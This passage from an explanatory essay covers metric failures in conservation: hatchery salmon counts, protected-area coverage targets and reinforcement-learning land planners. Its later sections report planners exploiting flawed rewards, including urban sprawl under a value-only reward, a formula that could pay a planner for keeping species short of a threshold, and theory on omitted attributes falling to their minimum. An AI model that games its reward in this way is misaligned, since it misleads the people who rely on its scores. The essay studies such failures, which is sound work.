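Each extra $1 million spent in a year was associated with about 374 more returning adults of each species, or roughly 1,500 in all, at about $670 a fish. But the returns that the model attributed to spending and releases were no larger than the estimate for hatchery fish alone, so the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the spending had done nothing for wild fish.

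That doesn't show that the spending did nothing. Both numbers in the subtraction are estimates, and their errors could hide a modest number of wild fish. The model also accounts for the ocean and the river's flow, but not for continuing damage to streams. If that damage grew while spending grew, the money may have kept wild runs from shrinking further, and the model would show little gain. Much of the money also didn't go directly to fish. Over the past 20 years, the largest federal spender, the Bonneville Power Administration, put 36% of its budget for these programmes into research and monitoring, 24% into habitat and 14% into hatcheries.

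Jaeger and Scheuerell also looked for lasting benefits. A restored stream should produce more fish year after year, while a hatchery has to pay for each new batch. If habitat work had kept producing fish, total spending over several years should have had a larger effect than a single year's spending. The effects were about the same. An extra $1 million a year for six years was associated with about 390 more adults of each species a year, compared with 374 for a single year. This test is fairly weak because spending grew over decades, and one year's spending was probably a fair guide to spending in earlier years.

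Federal courts, which also considered wild fish, repeatedly rejected the government's recovery plans and in 2016 found a lack of evidence that the listed runs were "trending toward recovery".

Hatchery fish may also harm wild ones by competing with them for food and space, spreading disease, eating them and interbreeding with them. A large mixed run also puts pressure on fishery managers to allow bigger catches, and fishing crews can't always avoid the wild fish in it. Suppose a river has 500,000 wild adults, and a hatchery adds 600,000. If competition and heavier fishing then reduce the wild run by a tenth, the total count rises to 1,050,000, while the wild run falls to 450,000.

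This is a causal failure, because releases raise the count without increasing the wild runs, and may reduce them. It can happen without bad faith, since hatcheries on the Columbia go back to the 1880s, long before the Council set its goal, and nobody built the early ones to improve that score.

### The case for hatcheries

The dams cut salmon off from much of their spawning ground, and Congress passed the Mitchell Act in 1938 to make up for this with hatchery production. Another federal plan, which compensates for four dams on the lower Snake River, runs 11 hatchery facilities meant to bring back 132,000 adults a year. For tribes, anglers and commercial crews who want fish to catch, a count that includes hatchery fish works fairly well. It fails as a measure of wild recovery, and the recovery plans also rely on hatcheries to rebuild wild runs.

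The argument there is over supplementation, the practice of releasing hatchery fish to spawn in the wild and rebuild a run. When a scientific report advised limiting the practice until researchers could better weigh its risks and benefits, the director of the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission replied that the tribes "question the value" of the report, according to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Tribes Critique ISAB Report, Detail Supplementation Success*. The tribes have a strong practical point where a run is close to disappearing, because waiting for better evidence is also risky.

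More returning adults can't settle that dispute, because supplementation is bound to produce some. Marking every hatchery fish would let counters leave them out, but the young of hatchery fish that spawn in the river carry no mark and would count as wild even if the run depended on new releases every year. The better test is to stop the releases in some rivers, continue them in similar ones, and see which runs hold their numbers over several generations.

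## Protected-area coverage as a target

Nearly every government has agreed to pursue higher protected-area coverage, the share of a country's land or sea inside parks and reserves. A government can raise this share just by signing a decree. Even if every hectare it reports is properly mapped and legally protected, the total may be a poor guide to how much nature the decrees saved.

### From 17% to 30%

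In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted Aichi Target 11, which called for protecting 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020. They narrowly missed the land target. In May 2021 protected and conserved areas covered 16.64% of land and inland water and 7.74% of the sea, according to Down To Earth's *DTE at COP16* (2024). Coverage of the sea did not pass 10% until 2026, as IUCN announced that April in *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026).

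By then the Kunming–Montreal framework, adopted in 2022, had set a new target. Its Target 3 calls for conserving 30% of land and inland water and 30% of the sea by 2030. Besides protected areas, it counts "other effective area-based conservation measures", which are places managed in ways that conserve wildlife over the long term, whatever their official purpose, such as drinking-water catchments or military land.

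In June 2026 coverage was 18.4% of land, excluding Antarctica, and 10.0% of the sea, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global trends in conserved areas* (2026). Marine coverage was 23.2% in national waters and 1.4% in the high seas. Land coverage has risen by 10.7 percentage points since 1990, and governments would have to add another 11.6 points in four years to reach 30%.

The Convention's 17th conference ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026, after the first global review of progress under the framework. The review "notes with deep concern" that governments will miss the goals unless they speed up. Down To Earth's *CBD COP17* adds that the world is on course to meet only one of the 23 targets for 2030, the one on climate impacts. The UN Secretary-General said, in remarks reported by Common Dreams' *As Biodiversity Summit Begins*, that coverage would reach only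 26% of land and 12% of the sea even if governments kept all their current pledges. Delegates agreed on the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities to 2030 that includes reforming harmful subsidies, raising more money and improving monitoring.

### Two forests with the same score

Suppose a government faces the same choice as the fund in the first section, between protecting a remote forest and one beside a road, but each now covers 100,000 hectares. Without protection, the remote forest would lose 0.1% of its remaining trees a year, and the roadside forest would lose 2%. Over ten years, that is about 1,000 hectares in the remote forest and 18,300 in the roadside forest. If protection stops all clearing, choosing the roadside forest saves about 18 times as much forest, but either choice adds 100,000 hectares to the country's protected-area coverage.

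The prices differ too. Say the remote forest costs $1 million to protect, because nobody wants the land, and the roadside forest costs $10 million, because farmers expect compensation. With $10 million the government could protect ten remote forests and report a million hectares, or protect the roadside forest and report a tenth of that. The ten remote forests would save about 10,000 hectares over the decade, a little over half of what the roadside forest would save. In general:

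coverage per dollar = 1 / price per hectare  
yearly saving per dollar = annual loss rate × share of clearing stopped / price per hectare

A government that maximises coverage per dollar ignores the loss rate and the share of clearing that protection would stop. This does little harm if the price of land rises as fast as the threat to it. In the example, the remote forests would be the better purchase if the roadside forest cost more than 18 times as much. If rangers could stop only half the clearing beside the road, that threshold would fall to nine times. In their 2015 paper, Pressey and colleagues likewise warn that strict protection of valuable land may only partly work, and may then achieve less than protecting land under less threat. So a government that buys cheap land is sometimes right, but nobody can tell from its coverage figure whether it was.

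Without falsifying anything, a government could give up 50,000 threatened hectares to a mining company, declare 50,000 remote hectares protected instead, and report the same coverage as before. Developers of avoided-deforestation projects gained credits from reference regions under more deforestation pressure than their own forests, but a government reporting coverage needs no reference region because the target has no baseline.

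### Where governments put their parks

Conservationists have long complained that parks consist of "rock and ice". Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, tested this on the protected areas of 147 countries. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and fitted a statistical model to predict which squares were protected, based on elevation, slope, suitability for farming, distance from roads and cities, and the number of species in the surrounding region. If a country's parks were a representative sample of its land, these features would not predict which squares were protected.

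In most countries, the characteristics of the land predicted a good deal about which land was protected. Protected land was farther from roads in 108 of the 134 countries where distance from roads mattered, and steeper in 107 of the 132 where slope mattered. The pattern for height was weaker, with protected land tending to be on high ground in 88 countries and on low ground in 52. Protected land was in regions with fewer species in 80 countries and in regions with more in 50. The result for farmland leaned the same way but could have been due to chance.

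Joppa and Pfaff then used the model to calculate each square's chance of being protected, given only its features. The average was 24% for protected squares and 8% for unprotected ones. The bias continued within the park systems. Strict reserves, where governments allow the least human use, tended to be on steeper, higher and more remote land than other protected areas, so their forest is probably intact partly because of the terrain.

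Siting of this kind reduces the impact of parks but doesn't eliminate it. *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* describes a related study in which Joppa and Pfaff compared protected land with similar unprotected land. The comparison shrank the apparent effect of protection in 80% of countries, but protection had still reduced the conversion of natural land in 75% of countries. In Costa Rica, parks nearer the capital and the main roads, and on gentler slopes, have prevented more deforestation than others.

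In *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations*, Venter, Magrach and colleagues (2018) compared protected areas created before 2004 with more recent ones to see whether governments had started choosing better sites. Neither group was concentrated where many threatened vertebrates live, and both seemed to avoid land suitable for farming. The areas added between 2004 and 2014 brought 85 threatened vertebrate species into the network for the first time. If governments had chosen land to protect unrepresented threatened vertebrates, they could have brought in 3,086 species with the same area, or 2,553 for the same cost.

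The same-cost figure is more damaging because it means a shortage of money doesn't explain the result. But like the simulated carbon fund in Pará, this comparison measures real choices against an ideal plan that no government had. Even a well-meaning ministry would have fallen short of 2,553, though it would probably have done better than 85.

At sea, there is more evidence about the strength of protection than about siting. Weak protection gives governments another way to keep costs down, and a reserve that forbids little upsets few fishing crews, wherever it is. A 2026 assessment by two campaigns, Campaign for Nature and Together for the Ocean, put effective protection at only 3.5% of the ocean, though governments have designated 10%. The gap is even larger for some habitats. Infobae's *Proteger el 30% del planeta para 2030 es posible* (2026) cites the assessment's estimate that 33% of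 mangroves are in reported protected areas but only 0.3% are effectively protected.

Recent marine reserves are also large, averaging nearly 30,000 square kilometres, about the size of Belgium. Governments have added about 5 million square kilometres of protected sea in two years and designated only 175 marine or coastal sites since 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Nearly 10% of global ocean now protected, 2% increase since 2024*. The additions include waters around Heard and McDonald Islands, an uninhabited Australian territory far out in the Southern Ocean. Remote waters aren't necessarily safe from fishing, because fleets travel long distances, so judging these reserves would require records of how much fishing took place there before they were protected.

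### What the target changed

Governments favoured cheap land for protected areas before they adopted Aichi Target 11. Joppa and Pfaff found this bias in a 2007 database of protected areas, most of which governments had created in the twentieth century. Venter and colleagues found the same bias before and after 2004. The relation between coverage and impact was already weak when governments made coverage a global target, so this differs from the case Goodhart described, in which a relation breaks down under pressure.

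Barnes, Glew and colleagues, in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, therefore argue more narrowly that the target rewards the old habit of protecting useless land and makes it look like success. They compare the target to judging a health service by its number of beds, regardless of whether it has trained staff or its patients survive. They cite Goodhart's law only as a prediction. Their best evidence is that ecological representation, or how evenly protection is spread among different types of region, improved over a decade no more than it would have if governments had placed new reserves at random. Random placement at least doesn't favour useless land, so this is weak evidence that the target made siting worse, but much better evidence that it failed to improve siting.

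Better representation would not fix the problem either. Pressey, Visconti and colleagues argued in 2021 that extent and representation are both poor guides to impact. If the remote forest and the roadside forest belong to the same type of region and contain the same species, protecting either one raises representation by the same amount. Barnes and colleagues similarly treat the representation indicator as a more specific area target. It would stop a government from meeting its whole quota with glaciers, but the government could still choose the least threatened land in every region. Venter and colleagues' count of 85 species also measures representation, not how many of those species were in danger on the land that governments protected.

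This failure is adversarial in the first section's terms, because governments have other aims, such as keeping farmers and mining companies content, that affect which land they protect. Its mechanism is causal, as with the remote park in that section. It takes much less cunning than the landowner needed to sell plots that the satellite overrated, because a minister need only prefer land that nobody will fight over, which is mostly land that nobody was about to clear.

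An agency with a different goal chooses different land. American parks as a whole are on marginal ground, but Joppa and Pfaff note that the country's wildlife refuges, which the government picks for breeding birds, are mostly on lower land with better soil.

Barnes and colleagues also list harms unrelated to location. Because the target is a threshold, a government that reaches it loses its reason to continue, even if its wildlife needs more. More than 50 countries already report at least 30% coverage on land. Another harm is dilution, in which a ministry adds parks but not staff. The world spends about $24 billion a year on protected and conserved areas, according to UA.News' *COP17 in Yerevan*, which relays reporting by Mongabay. These areas now cover 61 million square kilometres, so spending averages about $4 a hectare. If coverage rose to 30% of land and sea and the budget didn't grow,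 spending would fall to about $1.60 a hectare.

### The case for counting hectares

Remote land may not stay remote. Suppose a road reaches the remote forest after 20 years, and the forest would then lose 2% a year if unprotected. Over 50 years, protection there would save about 46,500 hectares, almost three-quarters of the 63,600 it would save beside the existing road, for a tenth of the price. Even if the road had only a one in ten chance of being built, the expected saving would be about 9,000 hectares, which is still more per dollar than protecting the roadside forest. The longer horizon favours the remote forest because the roadside forest loses less each year as it shrinks.

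There is a serious argument for protecting land before it is threatened, and there are signs that threats do arrive. In the tropics, oil and gas blocks overlap nearly 62 million hectares of protected and conserved land, and mining concessions overlap another 43 million, according to a study by the non-profit Earth Insight and others, reported in Down To Earth's *30x30 target’s race to protect nature slowed by extractive industry*. Many of the oil and gas blocks may never be drilled. But a park that looked pointless when the government declared it would have a large impact if it later kept drillers out.

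The overlaps can also support the opposite conclusion, because a government that lets companies explore inside a park may not defend it when they find something. Timing also matters, because the roadside forest loses a third of its trees in the 20 years before the road reaches the remote one. A government that could afford both would do best to protect the roadside forest now and the remote forest just before the road comes, but this plan fails if the remote forest's price jumps as soon as the road is announced. Choosing between the two forests therefore requires a forecast of threats and prices, and a government can meet an area target without making one.

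Barnes and colleagues themselves accept that the area number is a powerful motivator. It is simple, cheap to measure and easy to compare between countries, and it lets ministries with different priorities work toward the same goal. Since adopting the Aichi target in 2010, governments have established or recognised over 31 million square kilometres of conserved area, more than half of today's total. Nobody knows how much of this they would have protected without a target, so measuring the target's effect requires a baseline, just as measuring a park's does.

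Funding has lagged. Governments and others announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding in Yerevan, according to allAfrica's *COP17*, but that money is for many purposes besides parks. Protected and conserved areas receive $24 billion a year and need an estimated $100 billion to $180 billion.

As a first step towards replacing the coverage figure, Barnes and colleagues suggest estimating how much deforestation each forest park has prevented. A government that estimated its own baselines would have the same freedom to choose them that carbon developers had. Barnes and colleagues also propose changes that would need less data, such as a clause against "residual" parks, which are parks on land that no industry wanted.

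### Whether the quality clauses have moved any parks

In addition to 30% coverage, Target 3 calls for protection "especially" in areas of particular importance for biodiversity and ecosystem functions, and for systems of protected areas that are effectively managed, ecologically representative, well connected and equitably governed. Its defenders can fairly say that a government has not met the target if it reaches 30% by protecting empty ice.

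Aichi Target 11 already called for protected areas to be effectively managed, representative and connected, but their siting did not change up to 2014. These requirements have no numerical targets, and few governments report on them. Only 1.3% of the ocean is in protected areas whose management has been assessed and reported on. On land, governance assessments cover 0.22% of the land area.

The target's wording also leaves out threat. Heather Bingham, who heads the initiative that keeps the official database, told Anthropocene Magazine (*We're way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew*, 2026) that the target calls for areas placed where they will have the greatest impact on biodiversity. This reading is generous because a place can be important for biodiversity without being in danger.

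The Species Protection Index, which scores each species by how close its protected habitat comes to a target amount, rose by 6% on land in 2025, according to Map of Life's *Species protection rises 6% on land and 4% in the seas*. Land coverage rose from 17.6% in late 2024 to 18.4% in June 2026, a relative increase of less than 5% over a longer period. Recent additions therefore seem to have been better placed for species than the older parks. That is encouraging, but a single year is thin evidence, and the index measures only how much of each species' habitat is protected, so it would rise just as much if all the new parks were in the safest part of each species' range. Only 14% of threatened species have adequate habitat protection, and in the Amazon more than 40% of the places on land that conservationists have identified as most important for biodiversity are still unprotected.

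Countries can move towards 30% more cheaply by counting land that is already conserved than by creating parks. In a study published in *Nature* in October 2026, a team led by Helen O'Neill examined records from 25 countries and territories, covering about a tenth of the world's land, and extrapolated the results. The team estimated that 26.8% of land was already in some kind of conservation area in 2022. Veja's *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras* (2026) attributes 19.4 points of that to protected areas, including those missing from the international database. The other 7.4 points are places that could qualify as "other effective" measures but that no government has formally classed as such. Indigenous communities, private owners or local organisations care for many of these places.

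If governments recognised all of these places, they would close about 70% of the gap between 19.4% and 30%, but 51 of the 173 ecological regions in the study would still have less than 10% of their land under conservation. Recognition alone conserves nothing more, because somebody is already looking after the land. It could help a good deal if it gave a community the legal standing to refuse a mine. The rules require the community's consent. A government that is short of its quota in 2029 will find it easiest to recognise the places that no mining company or farmer has asked about.

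## Learned planners given one objective or several

A minister who has to protect 30% of a country can have officials look for land that nobody will fight over. A computer program can search the same map far more thoroughly for land that scores well on the formula its designers wrote. Several research groups now train such programs with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Three of their experiments, on a lake shore in Malawi, forests in South America and forests in the far north, ran entirely in simulation.

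The designers divide a map into cells and describe each cell with a few numbers, such as its price, its tree cover and its threatened species. A neural network, which starts with random settings, turns these numbers into a choice, for example which cell to restore next. A simulator then calculates how the map changes, and a formula converts the change into a reward. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the network to make choices that led to high rewards more likely. After thousands of rounds, the network has settled on a policy, a rule that gives an action for any state of the map.

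A learned planner is trained on a reward that stands in for the conservation goal, as a carbon score or coverage figure does elsewhere, and in a simulator that stands in for the land, so it can score well because of an error in the reward or the simulator.

### Land values beside Lake Malawi

In the single-author preprint *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) trained a planner on a square of 25 by 25 kilometres on Lake Malawi's western shore. Water covers 45% of the square, crops 25%, rangeland 20%, buildings 8% and trees only 0.3%. At each step the planner converted up to five hectares from one use to another within a 25-hectare cell. Yao's rules kept it from altering water or wetland and from adding crops or buildings in cells next to water.

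The reward was the change in the land's "ecosystem service value", an estimate in dollars of what people gain from each type of land. Yao took the ratios between land types from a global synthesis of more than 300 case studies and scaled them to a valuation of one wetland in southern Malawi. The values for land that the planner could change were these:

| Land cover | Value (US$ per hectare per year) |
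|---|---|
| Buildings | 295 |
| Crops | 246 |
| Trees | 238 |
| Rangeland | 184 |
| Bare ground | 0 |

In one run, Yao rewarded the planner only for total ecosystem service value. The total is the sum of each land type's area multiplied by its value per hectare, so the thousandth hectare of a type counts as much as the first. Turning a hectare of rangeland into forest adds $54 a year, but building on it adds $111, so the best plan is to build wherever the rules allow. If the planner could build on all the land outside water and wetland, that land's ecosystem service value would rise by about 28%, with no farm, pasture or tree left. The planner did expand the built-up area aggressively, and Yao describes the result as unrealistic urban sprawl.

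This is mostly an extremal failure. The averages come from places that mix towns, farms and forests, so they are a poor guide to a shore that is nearly all buildings. But the table was already doubtful, since few ecologists would agree that replacing trees with houses improves an ecosystem. A planner that reallocated only a few hectares would have done little damage using the table.

Yao then added terms for where things are:

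total = land value + T + 4C + 2B − 6W + 5S

T, C and B measure how much trees, crops and buildings each cluster together, W measures crops and buildings next to water, and S measures trees next to water. The sprawl stopped, buildings grew in clusters, forest patches joined up and trees spread along the shore.

But in the main version Yao also raised the value of crops by 35%, to $332, to represent farming methods that restore the soil. Crops were now worth more than buildings, and the planner turned rangeland and bare ground into cropland. By land value alone, crops overtake buildings once the increase passes 20%, so the main change to the landscape depended on whether one estimate was above 20%. The reward leaves out rangeland wildlife and the lake's more than 1,000 cichlid fish species that live nowhere else. The penalty for crops applies only in cells that touch water, so the planner isn't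 penalised for new farmland one cell further inland, even if its fertiliser washes into the lake.

The comparison between runs is rough because Yao used different training settings for the value-only run and compared the maps mainly by describing them. Yao also set training runs to stop if evaporation from soil and plants fell by more than 100%, which is impossible, so this safeguard had no effect.

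The trained planner was also a weak optimiser. A simple rule that tries every permitted change and makes the one with the highest immediate reward beat it on all 24 test maps, with an average gain of 12.95 against the planner's 8.50. The two did almost equally well on land value, but the rule did better on the added terms. Yao's planner had no information about where the water was, which probably explains why it left more crops and buildings on the shore.

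### A small weight on species

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (2026), Silvestro, Goria and colleagues used a program called CAPTAIN to train planners to choose land for restoration. The simulated region has the coastline, relief and climate of part of Central and South America, but the researchers invented its species, costs and damage. The planner restores 100 cells in each of 30 steps, for a total of about 30% of the land, the share in the Kunming–Montreal restoration target. Restoration removes all human disturbance from a cell at once, and plants then grow back and spread in from neighbouring cells.

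The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w_C × carbon + w_X × biodiversity + w_B × budget

The carbon score measures how much of the carbon lost to disturbance has returned, and the budget score falls as costs rise. The biodiversity score adds up the share of each species' population that lives in restored cells, with a weight of 1 for species of Least Concern, 8 for Near Threatened, 16 for Vulnerable, 32 for Endangered and 64 for Critically Endangered. The researchers divide these weights by their total, 121, so restoring cells that hold 30% of a Critically Endangered population adds about 0.16 to the score, while the same share of a Least Concern species adds 0.0025.

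Silvestro and colleagues kept the budget weight at 0.5 and split the remaining 0.5 between carbon and biodiversity in five ways: 0.5 and 0, 0.4 and 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, 0.1 and 0.4, and 0 and 0.5. They then ran the five trained planners on 100 simulated landscapes, each with 500 species.

The carbon-only planner gained 24% carbon on average, and 30% of species moved to a safer category. With a weight of just 0.1 on biodiversity, more than 70% of species moved to a safer category. Larger weights hardly improved on that, and the share was between 71% and 76% for all four planners that gave biodiversity any weight. The number of threatened species fell by a quarter under the carbon-only planner and by 62% to 69% under the other four. The biodiversity-only planner gained just over 11% carbon.

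The first step reduced the carbon gained per unit of cost by only a tenth. The researchers set a carbon price at which the carbon-only plan broke even, and at that price the 0.1 plan recovered 90% of its costs. If the two plans cost about the same, the carbon gain fell from 24% to roughly 22%.

One likely reason is that many cells offer nearly the same carbon for the money. A planner that optimises only carbon does not favour the ones with rare species, but even a small weight on those species can change which cells it selects. The optimisation program in Pará produced a similar trade-off between carbon and plant species.

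The planner also gave species more influence than the weight of 0.1 suggests. A score's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies between plans. Suppose the carbon score differs by 0.1 between a good plan and a bad one, and the biodiversity score by 0.5. With weights of 0.4 and 0.1, carbon changes the reward by 0.04 and biodiversity by 0.05, so biodiversity has slightly more influence. A manager who copied the weight of 0.1 into another scoring system could get a very different balance between the two.

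### Reward and verdict from the same simulator

The simulator also assessed whether a species had become safer, mainly by the share of its natural range that lay in restored cells where it now lived. At 10% the species moved down one category of risk, at 25% two, at 50% three and at 80% four. A second test moved it back up if its occupied range had shrunk since the start. The reward was based on the share of a population in restored cells, so the planner was trained on a measure very close to the share of range used to evaluate it.

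Red List assessors consider much more than this, and restoring part of a range may not save a species that hunters or a disease are wiping out. The thresholds are easy to reach when the planner restores so much land. Restoring 30% of the cells at random would cover close to 30% of an average species' range, enough for two steps down if the species lived there or came back. Some of the improvement would therefore come from restoring that much land almost anywhere. Training also helped, since the planners did substantially better than simple rules such as restoring the cells with the most threatened species relative to their cost.

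In the biodiversity formula as printed, a species' weight depends on its current category, so a species contributes less once its status improves. An Endangered species with 30% of its population in restored cells contributes 0.079, but the same population contributes 0.040 once the simulator moves the species to Vulnerable. The exception is the last species to leave a category, because the planner receives the maximum score for an empty one. A planner could in principle score higher by keeping a species just short of a threshold. These planners don't seem to have done so, since the biodiversity-only one left 73% fewer Endangered species than the carbon-only one, but they were very small networks, with hidden layers of three and two units.

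Four of the eight researchers, including the lead author, co-founded Captain Technologies, a London company listed among the paper's affiliations. They have an interest in showing that the method works, but they have published the code and data, so others can rerun the simulations with different criteria for judging the results.

### The Atlantic Forest

Silvestro and colleagues then retrained three of the planners on data from South America's Atlantic Forest, with maps of suitable habitat for almost 3,800 species of trees and shrubs. Each planner chose 4,800 cells of 10 by 10 kilometres, again about 30% of the region. The researchers had no measurements of how fast each species grows or how badly disturbance affects it, and they lacked Red List categories for some species. They filled the gaps with random draws and repeated each plan 30 times, which gives the ranges in this table:

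| Reward (besides budget) | Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | Species left with no restored habitat | High-risk species still at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 69.3–70.0 | 42–55 | 15–38 |
| Carbon and biodiversity equally | 54.3–58.8 | 3–16 | 0–4 |
| Biodiversity only | 30.1–36.9 | 2–8 | 0–1 |

High-risk species are the roughly 420 in the Endangered and Critically Endangered categories. The plan that weighted the two goals equally lost about a fifth of the carbon but left out far fewer species, and it cost 1% less than the carbon-only plan. The carbon-only planner mostly chose long, unbroken stretches of coast, while the biodiversity-only planner chose scattered areas. The two shared only 34.5% of their cells.

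The researchers didn't test a weight of 0.1 in the Atlantic Forest, so the evidence that some biodiversity can be gained with almost no loss of carbon comes from invented species. The Atlantic Forest result also becomes less certain as the weight on species rises. Across the 30 runs, 94% of the carbon-only plan stayed the same, compared with 74% of the biodiversity-only plan. When the researchers added errors to the carbon and cost data, the overlap fell as low as 51% in one test. A government could use these results to decide where to send surveyors before it buys land.

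The simulator also removes several problems found in carbon markets. Its landscape stays in equilibrium unless the planner restores something, so the baseline is the starting state, not a forecast that someone could inflate. Landowners don't respond to the plan, and clearing doesn't move elsewhere. The researchers left out single-species plantations because ecological restoration projects in Brazil don't use them. That is reasonable for Brazil, but it means the carbon-only planner couldn't raise carbon the cheapest way, by planting one fast-growing tree species. The 42 to 55 species it neglected therefore reflect the harm from choosing the wrong places, with the worst methods already excluded.

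### Carbon and frozen ground

Adding a second score helped in the CAPTAIN simulations because the planner could learn to raise both. In *BoreaRL*, Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) studied two goals that were much harder to achieve together, storing carbon in northern forests and protecting permafrost, soil that stays frozen from year to year. These forests store an estimated 30% to 40% of the carbon on land, much of it in permafrost. Planting trees there takes up carbon but can also warm the soil. Dark conifers absorb more summer sunlight, but they also catch snow that would otherwise insulate the ground from the winter cold. Whether a dense conifer forest protects the permafrost depends on the site and the climate.

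In the simulation, the planner manages a stand of trees for 50 years. Each year it can plant or remove up to 100 stems per hectare and choose a target share of conifers. The simulator then models heat, water and carbon through the year in steps of minutes and returns two rewards. The carbon reward is based on the year's net change in carbon. The thaw reward is

thaw reward = (cooling − 2.5 × warming) / 40

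where both quantities measure heat flow between the deep soil and the permafrost. Warming counts 2.5 times as much as cooling because thaw is often irreversible.

Planners rewarded only for carbon learned quickly, but those rewarded only for preventing thaw hardly learned at all. Carbon gives a clear signal every year, while a tree's effect on frozen soil is delayed and noisy, and differs between summer and winter. The carbon planners raised the stand to about 1,280 stems per hectare. The thaw planners stayed between 1,000 and 1,020, but Dsouza and colleagues caution that this may only reflect a failure to learn.

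The carbon reward also includes limits. The planner loses reward if the trees hold more than 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare or the soil more than 200. If the forest reaches 2,000 stems per hectare, the planner loses a full point, which cancels the largest carbon reward it can earn in a year. The limits are meant to keep the planner from accumulating more carbon than a real northern forest could hold, and they guard against the extremal failure of the overcrowded plantations in the first section. On average the carbon planners stayed well below the density limit, so something else kept density down, perhaps the simulator's higher death rate in dense stands. Such limits work only for quantities the designers thought of and at levels they know to be unrealistic.

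The researchers next trained planners on many sites and gave them a weight for each goal at the start of each run. A planner trained with one standard method ignored the weights. With all the weight on permafrost, it scored 8.8 for carbon and −0.2 for thaw. With all the weight on carbon, it scored 7.1 for carbon and −1.5 for thaw, so its carbon score was lower when carbon was its only goal. The researchers attribute this to the steady carbon signal drowning out the noisy thaw signal in training, which left the planner acting as if permafrost were not in its reward formula.

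A different method did manage both goals, by leaving difficult sites out of its training. It scored between 7.3 and 8.1 for thaw at every weighting, and its carbon score rose from 2.5 to 10.0 as the weight on carbon increased. The excluded sites were mostly further south, with much more potential for warming. Dsouza and colleagues also found that a site's characteristics largely determine how well any management can protect its permafrost, and they conclude that some sites are bad places to plant if both goals matter. That is useful advice for a forest agency, but it doesn't provide a way to protect the frozen ground at the harder sites.

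Even this method fell far short of the best possible result, which the researchers estimated at about 50 for each goal. The planner allowed about 0.1 megajoules of warming per square metre under the original thaw reward, which penalised warming more heavily, and about 5 under a version that treated warming and cooling alike.

### The attribute left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a general model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a program's reward counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The paper's first theorem states that if the program keeps raising its reward until it settles at some point, every attribute the reward omits will be at its minimum there.

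The program cannot settle while an omitted attribute, such as clean water, is still above its minimum, because it could raise its score by shifting resources from the water to something the reward counts.

An invented example shows how much a second metric can help. A park agency can spend up to 99 units of effort on carbon, species and clean water, with at least 1 on each. The value to the public is the product of the three efforts, so neglecting any one of them ruins the result. The agency first spends 25 units on each and leaves 24 unused. Then it lets a program choose the allocation, with a reward that multiplies only the attributes in the first column.

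| Reward counts | Carbon | Species | Water | Public value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the program) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15,625 |
| Carbon | 97 | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Carbon, species | 49 | 49 | 1 | 2,401 |
| Carbon, species, with at least 20 for water | 39.5 | 39.5 | 20 | 31,205 |
| Carbon, species, water | 33 | 33 | 33 | 35,937 |

Adding species to the reward makes the result 25 times better than with carbon alone, but still much worse than before the program took over, because water again ends up at its minimum. Setting a floor for water recovers 87% of the best possible value, even though the reward still doesn't count water. This fits another result in the paper, that harm is guaranteed only if the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough.

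The example also shows a weakness of weighted sums. If the reward were 0.6 × carbon + 0.4 × species, the program would put 97 units into carbon and 1 into species, because each unit moved from species to carbon raises the score. If the weights were reversed, it would do the opposite. Lake Malawi's land values work the same way, which is why a modest increase in the value of crops could replace one kind of land conversion with another. The contiguity terms there reduce this effect a little, because their scores level off as clusters grow.

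The theorem doesn't cover how far a program gets before it settles, and it assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, were mostly positive, but one concern was how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The CAPTAIN experiment gives that concern some support. The carbon-only reward left species out, yet 30% of them became safer. Removing disturbance from a cell helps trees and rare plants at once, and the planner could only restore land, not damage it, so the worst outcome for the species was roughly the state they started in.

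A planner that could also choose what to plant, or allow clearing in one place in exchange for restoration in another, would have no such floor. So the permitted actions can matter as much as the metrics. At Lake Malawi, the bans on altering wetland and on new buildings beside the water held even in the run that rewarded only land value.

### Tasks that nobody measures

Economists reached a related conclusion about people decades earlier. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. In its model, workers have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus for a measured task draws time away from the rest, so the employer may do better with no bonus.

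Suppose a ranger spends half the week planting seedlings and the other half removing snares and settling disputes with neighbouring farmers. The agency can count seedlings but has no reliable way to count animals that didn't die in snares. If it pays a bonus per seedling, the ranger has a reason to plant all week, which would double the seedling count and leave the snares in the forest. Measuring the seedlings more accurately wouldn't help, because the count was already accurate. The agency could also pay for each snare removed, but the ranger may then set a few to collect the bonus, as in the story of the cobras.

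A fixed wage works because the ranger has other motives, such as professional pride or a liking for wildlife. The planning programs have no such motives. Halving the bonus would make it influence a ranger less, but halving every weight in a planner's reward doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan's score also halves. An agency that wants to protect unmeasured work from a planner therefore has to limit what the planner decides. For example, it could let the program rank land for restoration and let managers decide how rangers spend their time.

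The BoreaRL experiments suggest that even a goal designers have measured and put into the reward can behave like an unmeasured task if its signal is too noisy to learn from. This would show up in a planner's separate scores for each goal at several weightings, but not in a single combined score. In BoreaRL, holding the stand at 1,000 stems per hectare earned a combined score of 4.3, almost the same as the 4.7 earned by the method that did not follow its instructions.

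### Baskets of metrics for sale

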